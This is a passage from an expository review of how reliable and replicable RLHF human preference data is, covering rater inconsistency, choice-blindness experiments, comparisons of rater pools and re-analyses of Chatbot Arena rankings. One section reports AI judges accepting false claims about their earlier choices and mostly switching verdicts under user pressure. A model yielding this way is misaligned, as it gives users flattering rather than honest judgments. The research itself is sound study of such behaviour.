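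The team classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement errors such as misreading, and one as a genuine but unsettled view. They concluded that the type of content strongly predicted the type of inconsistency. This is partly circular, because the coders decided whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They judged that nobody could for greetings, so they classed inconsistent scores for greetings as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

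Their evidence on wording is better. They compared each rater's scores on three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they considered equivalent. The two scores were within 15 points in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. Two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems averaged 79.6 and 64.7, and one rater scored them 100 and 0. A single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and small differences in wording might matter to an expert, but a 15-point gap between the two averages is hard to attribute to a handful of careless raters.

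### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that, in PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores averaging 13.19 points higher than those of the other half. If this is right, unstable raters make the dataset more permissive as well as noisier.

This analysis used a different measure of inconsistency, which didn't involve repeated items. For each rater and each harm theme, such as self-harm or privacy, the team calculated:

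$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{variance expected in a random set of the rater's scores}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do across themes. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but it can also result from careful judgment. One rater might give 20 to a request for advice on preventing self-harm and 90 to a request for self-harm instructions, while a stricter rater gives both 100. The first rater's scores vary more within the theme, but both raters might give the same scores again next week. Strict raters can look consistent because their scores cluster at the top of the scale, which could explain part of the 13-point gap.

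Average ratings are 13.19 points higher among the more consistent half of raters than among the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by about half that gap, or 6.6 points, rather than the over 13 points stated in the paper's abstract.

According to the abstract, filtering also flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The team tested this by repeatedly drawing panels of five raters and taking the majority view, with a score of 50 as the boundary for harm. Compared with panels from the full pool, panels from the consistent half gave a different label on 17 prompts, and panels from the inconsistent half did so on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so if the simulation used them all, 17 flips is 11%. The two counts add up to 28 flips, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine both comparisons.

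Removing the same number of raters at random would also flip some labels. If 52 of 100 raters consider a prompt harmful, a random 50 of the 100 will have a "not harmful" majority about 27% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report this control, so readers can't tell how many of the 17 flips come from removing inconsistent raters and how many from having fewer raters.

The 13-point gap in average scores is more than five times its standard error, so random removal would not normally produce it. The two halves differ, but probably in more than how stable their preferences are. A better test would rank raters by how often they repeat their own scores, then compare removing the least consistent raters with removing the same number at random. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. It generally did not for OpenAI's summarisation team.

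### Secretly swapping a rater's choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested raters with a method from psychology. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call choice blindness.

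Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific and asked each to choose between responses in 20 pairs from Anthropic's human feedback data. After some choices, a new page showed only the selected response and asked why the participant had chosen it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected response, labeled as the participant's selection. Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected.

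In one case, a participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star, then saw the rejected response in its place. That response wrongly called Lucifer a planet, but the participant praised its "specific and accurate information" and cited a detail that appeared only there. Psychologists call such an invented explanation a confabulation.

Most of the explanations were not like this. Wu used language models to trace each one to its source:

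| Explanation after a swap | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Described the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Described the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Too vague to trace | 71 | 35.5% |

Participants were thus more likely to defend their real choice than the false one. Some may not have reread the text on the second page, because they had just read it and had no reason to expect a trick. Others may have noticed but said nothing. Nine people reported none of their swaps during the task but described the manipulation afterwards.

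#### What a missed swap can establish

Wu interprets the experiment as a challenge to the assumption that raters have stable preferences. But the swap came after the choice, so the experiment tested whether people notice a change to the record, not whether they would choose differently if asked again. Someone who misses the swap may still make the same choice next time. The 69 explanations that matched the original choice are some evidence that people had reasons for it. Wu lists test-retest stability as a question for future work.

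The experiment shows that asking raters to explain their choices is a poor way to catch recording errors. It also gives reason for caution about written justifications, since at least 42 supported a response the writer had rejected.

Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2% for the share of undetected swaps. This interval treats all 200 trials as independent, but each participant contributed four. Since 39 people missed all four swaps, the other 11 made all 18 detections. Depending on how the detections were divided among those 11, the design effect is between about 1.6 and 2.3, and the corrected interval would be roughly 83% to 95% at its widest. The mistake therefore makes little difference to the conclusion that most swaps went unnoticed.

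A result more relevant to replication is that Wu's participants agreed with the original human choices in Anthropic's data only 56.1% of the time, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.12. Unstable preferences could contribute to this low agreement, but so could differences between the two groups or the fact that the original raters were judging replies in their own conversations.

### The same trick on AI judges

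Wu also tested 15 language models that developers might use in place of human raters. Each model judged 200 pairs of responses and explained its choices. Wu then thanked the model for choosing the response it had rejected and asked for more detail. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

In another version, the models first answered with only a letter, without reasons. Acceptance of the false statement rose significantly in four of the 15 models. The largest increase was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six models still rejected the statement almost every time. Both responses and the model's earlier answer remained in the conversation, so the models had more information than the human participants, and the test was closer to checking a transcript than to remembering a choice.

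Social pressure had a much larger effect. Wu correctly told the models which response they had chosen, but said the other was much better and suggested they reconsider. Across the 13 models with valid data, the median switching rate was 91.4%. This is evidence that a model's stated preference depends heavily on a user's opinion. It doesn't show that the model would give a different verdict if asked the original question again without pressure, so it has the same limitation as the human experiment.

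### Clear differences and weak preferences

The kidney studies suggest that raters are consistent when one response is plainly better, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many RLHF comparisons probably meet this condition. This helps the case for human feedback, but less so for comparisons between two strong models, where both responses may be good and the rater has to weigh one virtue against another.

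Defenders can also point out that averaging recovers weak preferences. If each rater chooses A with a probability of 75%, the majority of five independent choices is A 90% of the time, and the majority of 25 is A 99.7% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such preferences can be defensible. A rater's inconsistency is therefore not enough reason to discard the data.

Averaging across raters works only if they have an underlying preference and their errors are independent. If they have no preference, a larger sample moves the win rate toward 50%, which correctly reflects the lack of one. But a larger sample makes the wrong answer look more certain if something irrelevant pushes raters in the same direction. For example, more raters would not have removed the 15-point gap between the two reactor prompts. Researchers can detect such effects by varying the wording or the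 order of the responses.

Test-retest checks don't detect raters who consistently misunderstand the question. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can give the same ratings both times, even if the researchers meant something else.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that teams repeat 5% to 8% of each rater's items, preferably in a different session. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They also suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater to measure individual consistency, but that is too few to judge individuals. If a rater's true consistency is 74%, an estimate from 20 repeats has a margin of error of about 19 points. Twenty repeats from each of 50 raters would be enough to measure the group's consistency well, but not to identify which raters to exclude.

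## Comparing rater pools

A rater who gives the same answer every time may still disagree with most other people. Researchers test whether a result holds beyond the original raters by giving the same task to a second pool, such as people from another country, platform or profession. If the results differ, the researchers have to work out whether the two populations really disagree or the original finding has failed to replicate.

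Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time among younger raters and 45% of the time among older ones. A study whose raters are 80% young will find a win rate of 57% for A. A repeat study whose raters are 80% old will find 48%. This looks like a failed replication, although both studies measured their own raters accurately.

If both teams recorded their raters' ages, they can check for this by weighting young and old raters in the repeat to match their shares in the original. The win rate then returns to 57%. But if young raters chose A 60% of the time in the original and 50% in the repeat, the mix of ages can't explain the change. This check works only for characteristics the researchers recorded, and only with enough raters in each group.

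### Cross-replication reliability

Two pools can produce the same win rate while disagreeing about most of the items. To compare pools item by item, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, measure how well a rater from one pool agrees with a rater from the other, corrected for chance. They then divide by the geometric mean of the agreement within each pool:

$$\text{normalised agreement} = \frac{\kappa_{XY}}{\sqrt{\kappa_X \times \kappa_Y}}$$

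Here $\kappa_{XY}$ is the cross-replication reliability, which is the agreement between pools X and Y, and $\kappa_X$ and $\kappa_Y$ are the agreement within each pool.

For example, suppose raters choose between two responses, so guessing gives 50% agreement. Two raters from pool X agree 70% of the time, two from pool Y agree 75% of the time, and a rater from X agrees with a rater from Y 68% of the time. Corrected for chance, these figures become 0.40, 0.50 and 0.36. Dividing 0.36 by the geometric mean of 0.40 and 0.50, which is about 0.45, gives a normalised agreement of about 0.80.

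Agreement between pools is divided by agreement within pools because noise within a pool lowers both. If a team repeated a noisy study perfectly, raters from different pools would agree as poorly as raters from the same pool, and the normalised figure would be 1. The normalised figure is roughly the correlation between the two pools' average ratings if each item had unlimited raters.

Wong and colleagues applied the method to four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur labeled the same videos using the same platform and form.

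| Emotion | Pools | Agreement within each | Agreement between them | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | -0.03 | -0.06 |

For awe, raters hardly agreed even within the same city, so the low agreement between cities is mostly noise. For contentment, raters agreed fairly well within each city, but those in Kuala Lumpur and Mexico City did not agree with each other at all. Kuala Lumpur raters also did not match those in Budapest, whereas Mexico City and Budapest raters matched well (0.85 normalised). The Kuala Lumpur raters may have seen contentment in different faces, understood the word differently or settled on a local rule for using it. The statistic can't distinguish between these explanations.

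The method needs at least two ratings per item from each pool, which most of the data behind the founding RLHF papers lacks. It is also unstable when agreement within the pools is low. If agreement between the cities on awe had been 0.11 instead of 0.08, the normalised figure would have risen from 0.69 to over 0.9. Because the method compares the pools item by item, a high value doesn't guarantee that they will pick the same winner between two nearly tied models.

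### Crowd workers and experts

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared crowd workers with English teachers. Both groups rated short stories written by people and by OpenAI's GPT-2, scoring grammar, coherence, relevance to a prompt and likability from 1 to 5.

The teachers distinguished the human stories from GPT-2's. Crowd workers gave both kinds similar average scores when they saw one kind at a time, but scored the human stories significantly higher when they saw the two side by side. The gap between experts and crowd workers therefore depended partly on the format, and RLHF normally uses side-by-side comparisons. Current models write far better than GPT-2, so this result doesn't show that crowd workers can rank today's chatbots as experts would.

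Karpinska and colleagues also ran the same task on three different days, each time with new crowd workers who had good approval records and lived in English-speaking countries. Another run used workers with equally good records who lived elsewhere. The table shows the average scores from each run for the same 200 human-written stories.

| Workers | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
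| English-speaking countries, day 1 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| English-speaking countries, day 2 | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| English-speaking countries, day 3 | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| Other countries | 3.82 | 3.45 | 3.25 | 3.32 |

The three days give a baseline for how much scores change when the type of worker stays the same. On coherence, workers from other countries scored the stories 0.47 points below the lowest of the three days, so this looks like a real difference between the pools. On likability, the gap between countries would have been 0.41 using only the day 2 data, but 0.05 using only the day 1 data. Few comparisons of rater pools include such a baseline, and without one it is easy to mistake ordinary variation for a cultural difference.

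Careless work explains some of the variation. On day 2, workers agreed with one another no better than chance. Removing ratings from workers who typically took under 40 seconds per story raised the day 2 coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33. The same rule would remove 42% of ratings on average across all the experiments.

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, reports that crowd workers can agree very little with linguists, and that automatic metrics sometimes match high-quality ratings better than crowd workers do. It also cites evidence that crowd workers tend to judge a text's form more than its content.

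Carelessness is a less likely explanation for the disagreement between experts and crowd workers in DICES, the set of 350 chatbot conversations that Pandita and colleagues used in their simulations. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdict of Google's safety experts with the majority view of 104 US raters. The two differed on 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, only the experts chose "unsafe", and in 4% only the crowd did. Random errors would mostly cancel out in a majority of 104 people, so the experts were probably applying a stricter standard. Because the experts also write the company's rating guidelines, their verdict is the better guide to whether a conversation breaks company policy. The crowd's verdict is the better guide to what the public considers unsafe.

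### Countries and demographic groups

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to compare preferences across countries. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked with 21 language models and scored the responses on a slider. The sample still leaned toward Western countries, with more than 40% of participants from the UK and US.

Model rankings changed with the participants' region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, a small Llama model from Meta fell seven places in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven places in Africa. But random samples of 100 participants from the whole pool were too noisy to separate the top 10 models clearly. These regional figures also show only each model's largest rise or fall, which exaggerates the typical change. A fair test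 would compare them with the largest changes in random groups of the same size.

Participants also chose their own topics, and these differed by region. For example, people from the US asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. Some models did better on controversial topics and others on open-ended requests, so people in two regions could have the same tastes and still rank the models differently because they asked about different things. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by balancing the types of conversation, but they did not balance the exact prompts.

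People within the same country also differed widely. In the US sample, participants would choose the most popular model over three randomly selected others only 45% of the time, compared with 25% if all models were equally popular. Some of this variation comes from raters scoring the same response inconsistently, as Ghafouri and colleagues found in this dataset.

The choice of raters still affected who benefited. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of 100 people choosing one model for everyone. Panels of US men tended to choose models that suited the whole US sample less well than the models representative panels chose. Panels of white participants appeared to choose slightly better models for the whole sample than representative panels did, but worse ones for non-white participants.

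DICES allows a cleaner comparison of demographic groups, because Aroyo and colleagues had people from several age and ethnic groups judge all the same conversations. Among the ethnic groups, Latine raters agreed with one another most by one measure, and white raters did by two others.

Differences between individual raters make such group effects hard to measure, however many conversations each person rates. After exclusions, the five ethnic groups had 13 to 25 raters each. If raters' personal rates of calling a conversation unsafe had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (an illustrative figure), two groups of 22 would have to differ by about 17 points for a study to have 80% power. The exclusions may also affect the comparison, because they removed 23% of the men but only 8% of the women. The team excluded 19 raters in total for signs of low quality, such as working too fast or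 giving every conversation the same label.

#### Larger samples in 2025 and 2026

Meta's Community Alignment dataset is much larger. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least 10 people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can separate differences between raters from differences between prompts.

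The team also surveyed 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of five countries. Participants chose among four responses to everyday requests, such as travel tips or help with a wedding toast. The researchers had picked three of the responses to express different values, for example traditional, secular or balanced ones. In every country, choices varied widely around a balanced average, and the five distributions looked similar. On these values, individual differences were far larger than differences between countries.

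That result may not extend to other subjects. Countries do differ on the same value scales in the World Values Survey, which asks about topics like religion and abortion. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier on survey answers from five countries, and the classifier identified a respondent's country 89% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Such a classifier can combine many small differences, so the countries may still overlap a lot on any single question. The result still suggests that country matters more for moral and political questions than for wedding toasts.

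PLURAL contains about 500,000 preference pairs representing people in 20 countries, more than Community Alignment has. But language models wrote the pairs from survey answers, so the dataset can't show whether people in those countries would choose the same responses.

Zhang and colleagues also found that rater pools can appear to agree because the responses they rate are too similar. They tested 21 language models, whose English responses nearly all leaned toward secular and individualistic values. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four responses from one model contained no traditional response, or none that emphasised security. Two populations could disagree strongly about religion and still give matching ratings if every response were secular. For Community Alignment, they therefore prompted a model to write responses that reflected different values.

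Sharma and colleagues found in earlier preference data that people tend to favour responses that match a user's views. This tendency looks weaker in Community Alignment. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) checked 9,432 English comparisons from that dataset and found that the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 16.5% of cases and less agreeable in 15.7%. The change of raters and responses may explain the difference from the earlier finding, but because both changed, it can't be attributed to the rater pool alone.

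#### Scores and rankings

The story ratings clearly show that scores change between pools. Rankings change too, but the evidence that different populations prefer different models is weaker. The largest change in rankings appeared when Kirk and colleagues compared PRISM with Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between anonymous models. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, while Zephyr, a small open model, did significantly better. But PRISM participants discussed more controversial subjects, and the researchers had told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, so the raters were only one of several differences. To settle the question, two populations would have to judge the same responses to the same prompts, with a second sample from each population as a baseline.

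### Raters who use AI

A pool's results may also change because its members let a language model do the work. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk had used a language model when asked to summarise research abstracts. They based this on workers' keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text. A follow-up study put the share at around 30%, and found that it fell by about half when researchers asked workers not to use a model and made copying text harder.

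Those estimates are old and come from writing tasks, so they don't show how often raters use AI to choose between responses today. A choice between two responses leaves no text to run through a classifier. Raters also have less to gain from using a chatbot to choose, since clicking at random is quicker. But a chatbot could help them pass consistency checks or write the explanations that some studies require.

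Heavy AI use by raters could make a study look more reliable. If many raters copy the same model's choices, they will agree with one another more, and a repeat on the same platform will probably give the same result. Wong and colleagues suggest having trusted raters judge a random subset of the items, and treating much higher agreement among crowd workers than among trusted raters as a possible sign of collusion. The same check could reveal shared use of a model. Researchers could also test whether crowd workers' choices match a popular chatbot's more closely than supervised raters' choices do.

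### Raters under strain

Working conditions could also influence what raters choose. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that raters under sustained stress come to favour responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support, but they have not measured this effect. Their evidence comes mainly from content moderation, where workers see large volumes of disturbing material with little support. It is unclear how many RLHF raters work in similar conditions.

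They argue that this bias would not average out. Suppose stress raises the chance of choosing the more comforting response by 15 percentage points, and 20% of ratings come from stressed raters. Raters overall would then choose that response 3 percentage points more often (0.20 × 15), however many take part. Training could amplify this shift. These numbers are illustrative, and the true shift could be zero.

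Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that raters' preference for comforting responses grows with their exposure to distressing content, but only companies have the records needed to test it. They also predict that the effect on trained models is strongest for prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest for factual questions.

Their planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of an open model, Tulu 3, from successive stages of training, and measure features such as how soon a response offers emotional support. The pilot would test whether those measures are reliable. It would not test whether stress affects raters, and GPT-4o rather than people rated the new comparisons used in Tulu 3's preference training. A stronger test would randomly assign raters to distressing or neutral material, then have both groups judge the same pairs of responses. They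 propose experiments of this kind but note that these would need ethical review.

### Noise or legitimate disagreement

Researchers who treat differences between pools as noise try to remove them by screening raters, training them to a common standard and checking them against a trusted group. On this view, a replication should recruit people in the same way and reproduce the overall result, with normalised agreement close to 1. This approach makes sense when the question has a right answer, such as whether a summary contains an error. In a case like DICES, though, it would mean counting most of the 104 raters as mistaken whenever they disagreed with the experts.

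Others regard the differences as legitimate disagreement that an average hides. In the opening example, the finding to replicate would be that younger raters prefer A and older raters prefer B. A repeat succeeds if it finds the same preference in each group, even if its overall win rate is different. This standard is more demanding because detecting a 5-point gap between two groups takes roughly 1,570 independent comparisons from each. The combined total of about 3,140 is four times the number needed to detect a 55% win rate in a single population.

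Ghafouri and colleagues point out that whole groups of raters, not only individuals, may interpret a criterion such as helpfulness differently. Training a separate model for each group would then be the wrong remedy for their disagreement, because the groups might agree if the question were clearer. Researchers can check for this by asking raters what they took the criterion to mean, or by repeating the comparison with more specific questions.

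Researchers who treat disagreement as legitimate can also blame almost any failed replication on a different population. To guard against this, they can name the groups they expect to differ and predict the direction of the difference before collecting data, then draw two separate samples from each group. If two samples from the same group differ as much as samples from different groups, the results don't support blaming the population.

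## Re-analysing existing preference data

Two studies can also disagree because their authors analysed the ratings differently. Researchers can test how much a result depends on such choices by re-analysing the original ratings, without recruiting new participants.

### Choices open to the analyst

Anyone who turns a set of votes into a claim that model A beats model B has to make at least seven choices:

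- How to treat ties. Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, counts a tie as half a win for each model. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, dropped ties when they used the same site's votes for training.
- Which votes to exclude. *RSI Arena* (2026), a four-day voting experiment, kept 1,291 of 1,685 votes, mainly by requiring that voters had time to read both answers. A different minimum time would keep different votes, as would filtering out inconsistent raters.
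- How to combine ratings. In the repeat of August's fact-checking study, one rule for combining two raters gave a narrow winner and another gave a three-way tie.
- Whether to adjust for the length or style of the responses.
- Which prompts to count. Chatbot Arena's official analysis thins out votes on the 0.1% most repeated prompts, which cuts 1,799,991 votes to 1,670,250, according to *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026).
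- When to stop collecting votes.
- Which model versions to report, and against which rival. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) had AI judges compare models with a single baseline model. The resulting ranking correlated with Chatbot Arena's at 0.43 when the baseline was Athene V2 Chat and at 0.54 when it was GPT-4.1 Mini.

With seven choices and three options for each, there are 2,187 ways to analyse the same votes. Nearly all of them will agree if one model is far ahead, but if two models are close, an analyst who tries several can often find an analysis that favours the model they prefer.

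### How extra analyses produce false positives

Suppose raters have no real preference between A and B. Each analysis then has a 5% chance of finding a significant difference anyway. If a researcher runs k independent analyses, the chance of at least one false positive is:

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

The risk of at least one false positive is 23% for five analyses and 40% for ten. For a researcher who would only report a result that favours A, the risk is about half that, 12% and 22%, because half of all false positives favour B.

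These figures are only a guide, because real analyses of the same votes are correlated. Dropping ties and counting them as half-wins both use the same decisive votes, so if one method gives a false positive, the other probably will too. The risk of at least one false positive would be only 5% if all five analyses always agreed, and it cannot exceed 25%, the sum of their separate risks.

Suppose a researcher tests for a difference after every 200 votes, up to 1,000, and stops at the first significant result. If the five tests were independent, the overall risk of a false positive would be about 23%. The risk is actually about 14%, because each test includes all the earlier votes and the tests are therefore correlated. With ten such tests it is about 19%, nearly four times the 5% the researcher would report.

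### How few votes decide first place

Most re-analyses of preference data use votes from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. The site's operators fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes, so they can rank models that voters have never compared directly. On the site's scale, a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of about 64%.

These re-analyses can reveal fragility, bias or error. A fragile ranking depends on a handful of votes, and collecting more votes makes it more stable. A biased ranking systematically favours some models, so collecting more votes the same way only makes the wrong order look more certain. An error is a recorded preference that the rater never expressed, and someone has to find and correct it.

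In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change the top model. Trying every pair of votes in a set of 57,477 would mean refitting the ranking about 1.65 billion times, so the team instead estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and refitted the ranking once to check. This method can miss rankings that a few deletions would change, but every reversal it finds is real.

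Deleting two votes was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same model. In those votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence because the Bradley-Terry model adjusts scores in proportion to how unexpected a result is. A model's score drops nearly twice as much when it loses to an opponent it should beat 95% of the time as when it loses to an equal.

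| Source of votes or results | Total | Deletions needed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench did best because it uses expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions. But it covers only six models, and its top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, may have been further apart. The basketball results support this second explanation, because no rater decides who wins a game, yet removing 17 of nearly 110,000 games changed which team came first. When so few deletions change the top rank, it mainly shows that the top two are close.

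The percentages can also mislead, because a lead can be a smaller share of the votes and still be significant as a dataset grows. In 10,000 decisive votes between two models, a lead of about 196 votes is just significant, and deleting 197 of the leader's wins (2%) would reverse it. In a million votes, the just-significant lead is about 1,960 votes, or 0.2%. A large study's result can therefore be statistically sound even if deleting well under 1% of the votes would reverse it, although a lead that depends on two votes is effectively a tie.

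#### Follow-ups in 2026

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also tested the effect of reversing votes. On the same Chatbot Arena data, reversing three votes changed the top model. Changing it by deleting votes took five deletions, compared with two in the earlier study. For WebDev Arena the two teams' counts were 179 and 18, while for MT-bench both found 92. The teams may have differed in how they handled ties or searched for influential votes, which could explain the gaps and would mean that the results of robustness tests also depend on analytic choices.

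They also tried a stricter criterion, which required the new leader's confidence interval to lie entirely above the old leader's. Meeting it took 13 times as many changes on average. Thirty random changes barely affected the overall order, so carelessness by a few voters is a much smaller threat than the worst case.

*Certified Corruption Budgets* calculated how many forged votes one model's lead over another could provably survive. In the set of 1.8 million votes, the clearest leads could survive about 2,000, while the closest had no guarantee. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4 Turbo was guaranteed to survive 345 forged votes if that were the only pair examined. The figure fell to 225 when the analysis allowed for all 16,512 ordered pairs of models, because a claim chosen from thousands of comparisons needs stronger evidence.

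### Private testing and selective publication

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that companies could bias Chatbot Arena's results by testing several unreleased versions of a model, seeing the scores and publishing only the score of the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which also competes on the site.

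Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because the highest score is partly due to luck. To show this, the team secretly submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap. Each score has a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. But a company that can discard the lower score benefits from noise without improving its model.

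The two sides disagreed much more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues estimated it by simulation. One passage of their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve, and that the width the researchers chose for the curve determined the result. The operators' own simulation, which used identical models and real Arena data, found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

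A rough calculation supports the operators' figure. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-scoring of 50 identical models would on average score about 14 points (2.25 standard errors) too high, though ties would reduce this slightly. An 11-point lead means a win rate of only 51.6%, but it can still move a model up several places in the ranking where scores are close.

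Real versions are not identical, so one version's higher score may reflect both luck and a real difference. Two different versions of a larger model submitted by the Cohere team scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap about twice its standard error. Arena's operators argue that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its better version. That is reasonable if the company releases the version it tested and if Arena votes reflect what other users want.

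The first condition failed for Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators wrote, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the listed version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the publicly available version separately.

#### Would new votes remove the bias?

The operators also argue that the bias disappears as new users vote. Suppose a score includes 3,000 test votes that inflate it by 11 points. Another 9,000 votes would reduce the inflation to just under 3 points. Counting only votes cast after the company had chosen its version would avoid this inflation entirely, and a replication needs new data for the same reason.

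Arena promised a partial version of this remedy. If a company tests more than 10 models in parallel, the site will mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes are in. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score, including those of versions that companies never release. Arena's operators had earlier replied that they publish only the released model's score. Willison objected that a company can see all its scores before choosing which model to release.

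Another dispute was mostly about definitions. The critics estimated that fully open-source models had received 8.9% of the site's data, and the operators countered that open models accounted for 40.9%. The operators' figure includes open-weight models such as Llama, which the critics counted separately at 29.7%. The critics' two categories add up to 38.6%, close to the operators' figure.

The critics also found that adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The operators objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge. The experiment is good evidence that a company can train for Arena-style prompts, but it doesn't show how much human voters would notice the difference.

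### Adjusting for length and style

If voters tend to favour long answers, a model can climb the ranking by writing more. Analysts can adjust for this by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B + \beta d))}$$

Here d is the difference in length between the two responses, and β is the effect of length, which the analyst estimates from the votes. Suppose A writes longer answers and wins 60% of the time, so the terms in the inner brackets add up to about 0.41. If length contributes 0.25 of that 0.41, A's adjusted win rate is 54%. If length contributes 0.50, its adjusted win rate is 48%, and B is ahead.

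In August 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators introduced an adjustment of this kind for length and formatting, such as headings and lists. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length can affect AI judges even more. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 23% when it was told to be concise and 64% when it was told to be verbose. After the benchmark's makers adjusted for length, the range narrowed to 42–52%.

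A long answer may win because it contains more useful information. Adjusting for style then removes part of what makes the model good, so the adjusted ranking is not necessarily more accurate. The unadjusted ranking estimates which model voters prefer as the models are, and the adjusted one estimates which they would prefer if both wrote in the same style. A researcher who chooses between the rankings after seeing the results is more likely to report a win, since either ranking could show one.

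A reward model can also favour long answers when its raters did not, so this bias is only weak evidence that the raters preferred them. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's human feedback data after randomly swapping some of the labels. The correlation between score and response length was 0.16 with the original labels. It rose to 0.39 when Wu swapped half of them, which left no information in the labels about what raters preferred.

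### Voters who become harder to please

The period a dataset covers can matter too, because raters' standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models whose versions stayed the same throughout. The share of votes in which raters judged both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that voters saw often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

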